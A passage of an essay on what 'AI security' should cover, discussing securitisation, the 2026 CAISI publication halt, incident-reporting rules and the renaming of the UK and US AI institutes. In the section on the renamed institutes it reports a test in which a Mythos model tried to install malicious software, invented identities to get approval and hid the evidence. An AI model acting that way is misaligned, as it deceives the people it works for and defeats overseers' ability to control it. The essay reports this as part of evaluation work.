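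Baldwin recommends this kind of comparison, which he calls the marginal value approach. It is less reliable for attacks than for accidents, because thieves may move on to the hospital with the weakest defences. The alarms would have been the better first purchase if they cut the chance of theft by more than three percentage points, but nobody can estimate that chance very precisely.

### When everything counts as security

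Baldwin also gives the main reason not to widen the definition too far. If security covers threats to everything a state values, it becomes almost the same as national welfare and no longer helps anyone choose between goals.

If three ministries use "AI security" to describe a backup for the ambulance service's translation model, AI tutors in schools and a chip factory, the label doesn't help the finance minister decide which to fund first. Baldwin describes how navies that want frigates and educators who want scholarships both appeal to national security. Cherp and Jewell found the same habit in energy policy, where people relabel other causes as energy security to give them higher priority.

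Some writers go further and count only urgent or drastic threats as security threats. Baldwin objects that this rules out trivial security problems by definition, so security takes priority in every spending decision before anyone has compared the costs. People don't put security above everything else. Baldwin notes that prehistoric people may have lived in caves for safety, but they still went out to find food.

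Baldwin's warning, though, is about how many values security protects, and he readily included earthquakes among the causes of loss. A government can therefore count every cause and still keep a short list of things to protect, such as emergency calls, payments and hospital records. Cherp and Jewell similarly limit energy security to vital systems. A chatbot's bad medical advice would then be a security matter only if the service that gave it was on the list.

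### What the label lets governments do

A short list doesn't stop governments from misusing the word "security". *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) developed the theory of securitisation, which holds that an issue becomes a security issue because a speaker, usually a politician, has persuaded an audience that it threatens the survival of something people value. The government can then take exceptional steps, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that would otherwise have to go through ordinary politics.

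Welch disagrees. He argues that security doesn't depend on what anyone says about it, that threats need not be existential, and that people can be wrong about whether something is in danger. His view fits AI better, because a hospital can lose its model whether or not a minister has mentioned the risk. But the political warning still holds, since a government can exploit a real danger.

In June 2026, in a documented case of secrecy in AI, Trump administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing AI models, to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. He had pushed for security to count for more in judging models.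 CAISI kept testing models but no longer made the results public. Congress began asking why in August, and CAISI had still not resumed publication in early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

A White House spokeswoman defended Cairncross as protecting Americans while promoting innovation. A better defence is that a report on how testers got round a model's safeguards could help others do the same. But the officials stopped all the centre's public assessments, including comparisons of models' performance that could have helped a hospital choose a supplier.

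Worries about supply can justify unusual spending too. In April 2026 Britain launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund to invest in domestic companies. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* gives the example of Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug-design company founded by Google's parent company. Isomorphic may be a good investment, but funding it would not restore discharge letters if Microsoft's cloud failed.

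Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, defends the broader concern about dependence in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, arguing that if the state can't control the technologies the country depends on, neither can its people. In September, for example, there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers until a US review was complete. By 12 October the testers were evaluating the latest models, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

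The narrow definition would not have prevented the secrecy in Washington, because officials were worried about models that can carry out cyberattacks. The order that cut off Fable 5 also came from a fear of misuse. A wide definition could still give governments more occasions to impose secrecy or issue such orders. A chip shortage can last for years, and so could a government's emergency measures to deal with it.

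### Reporting accidents without helping attackers

Secrecy is a particular problem for anyone who has to prevent both accidents and attacks, because preventing accidents depends on telling many people what went wrong. Suppose an AI tool sometimes puts one patient's notes in another patient's letter when two doctors ask for drafts at the same moment. Every hospital that uses the tool would want to know immediately. But a dishonest employee could use a full description of the fault to read a stranger's records.

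The hospital can release the information in stages. It gives the supplier the full details, advises other hospitals to check the name on every page, and publishes the cause once the supplier has fixed it. The advice protects patients without explaining the trick, although a clever reader may guess it.

The EU's NIS2 Directive uses one reporting process for accidents and attacks. After discovering an incident, an organisation has 24 hours to send an early warning, generally 72 hours to send a first assessment, and then another month to send a final report with the likely cause. These reports go to a national authority or response team, which can inform the public if necessary. Every three months, each country sends the EU's cybersecurity agency anonymised totals, including near misses that organisations have chosen to report. These totals are safe to share, but another hospital couldn't learn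 from them how to avoid mixing up two patients' notes.

Britain may adopt a similar scheme with rules specific to AI. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes planned amendments on loss of control over AI, which would cover serious incidents and near misses.

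Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro that the plans had no timetable and that the duty to report might fall only on the victims. That would be a serious weakness, because a victim can't report a break-in it doesn't know about. Services Australia learned of the break-in at Medicare only when OpenAI told it.

Developers can also publish a test's results but keep the test private. In October 2026 Scale AI announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the US testing centre. The questions cover knowledge that could help someone make either useful or dangerous substances. Scale reported that the best models got about 67 percent right, and that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains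 that Scale holds back the data so that models can't learn the test in advance. The US centre could publish more of its own findings in the same way.

### The renamed institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States followed with its own. Each government has since removed "safety" from its institute's name.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would get a new team on criminal misuse and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nevertheless said that its work "won't change", and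 its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

Nearly all the risks on that list involve someone who means harm, so AISI seemed to be adopting the intent-based definition. But ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that risks might also come from the models themselves. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* presents the rebranding as a shift towards defence, while OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026) describes a broader mandate that covers both safety and security.

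AISI's later work supports the broader reading. In a summer 2026 test, one of Anthropic's Mythos models tried to install malicious software, invented identities to get people's approval and then tried to hide the evidence. Nobody had specifically told it to do these things, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. In November AISI warned the prime minister that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to oversee them.

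Bias is the clearest omission. Kyle had said his own department would deal with bias, but in July 2026 the government announced it would scrap that department and divide its work, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, raised a different objection in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. Khlaaf warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to the approval of systems before they were ready for military use. AISI's checks don't look superficial, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published lists of vulnerabilities AISI found in their models. But Khlaaf also wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships, and AISI still relies on companies to give it access voluntarily.

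The American change came on 3 June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, turned the US institute into CAISI. In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But he still wanted the centre to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems. A year later he signed the order that cut off Fable 5 on national security grounds.

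In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw the renaming as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie reports ARI's more favourable view that the institute would continue its core mission under a new name.

CAISI continued its testing. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, counts more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. But the centre's public role shrank. In April the White House removed a new director within days, his successor resigned after a few months, and by November the centre had no permanent head. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics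 feared this would let politics affect the findings, while supporters thought it might bring the centre more money and influence.

In the autumn the administration renamed the centre again, calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to match President Trump's preferred term for AI. A bill that a House committee advanced in June would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would name it the "Center for AI Security and Innovation".

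Only the British institute has "security" in its name, and it has continued to publish findings while the American centre has largely stopped. Money and authority probably matter more than the name. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the American centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order but had little influence on the decision.

Neither body's main work would help much with an ordinary outage. The AI Security Institute says its mission is to help governments understand the risks that advanced AI poses, which do not include risks to AI, such as a flood in a data centre.

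### One goal, separate teams

A hospital or government could combine a broad goal with separate methods. One person would be responsible for keeping vital AI systems running. One team would plan for the worst an intelligent opponent could do, another would study faults and human mistakes, and a third would monitor suppliers, contracts and spare capacity. This would preserve the difference in methods that Lin and colleagues care about, and someone would still be responsible for dealing with a model's retirement.

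The teams' work would still conflict. Restarting a failed machine may restore service sooner, but it can erase traces of an intruder. The teams need to agree beforehand when to restart at once and when to copy the machine's memory first.

Separate teams are also expensive. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five people working 36 hours a week. Three teams would need about 14. A hospital could instead have one duty officer who starts the recovery whatever the cause and calls specialists when needed, but that officer has to know enough about all three fields to call the right ones.

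Another cost is that government bodies have more to coordinate when responsibility for security is split between departments, as it was in Britain's reorganisation of July 2026. AI policy moved to the Cabinet Office, while cyber security went to the department for culture, media and sport. Penketh reports in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that the business department took over the screening of investments for security risks. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic told SC Magazine UK that cyber security had moved to a department where it was not part of the "primary remit". In October the government said that AISI, the culture department and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out together how to respond to incidents with AI agents.

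The United States has moved towards making one body responsible for all matters relating to AI. International Business Times' *Trump Expands On Plans For New Superintelligence Force* (2026) describes this new body, led by the Director of National Intelligence. This could prevent gaps between departments, but intelligence agencies are used to keeping secrets, and preventing accidents requires people to share information. A hospital could avoid a similar bias by putting a senior doctor in charge, who needs the letter to arrive and has no reason to favour any of the three teams.
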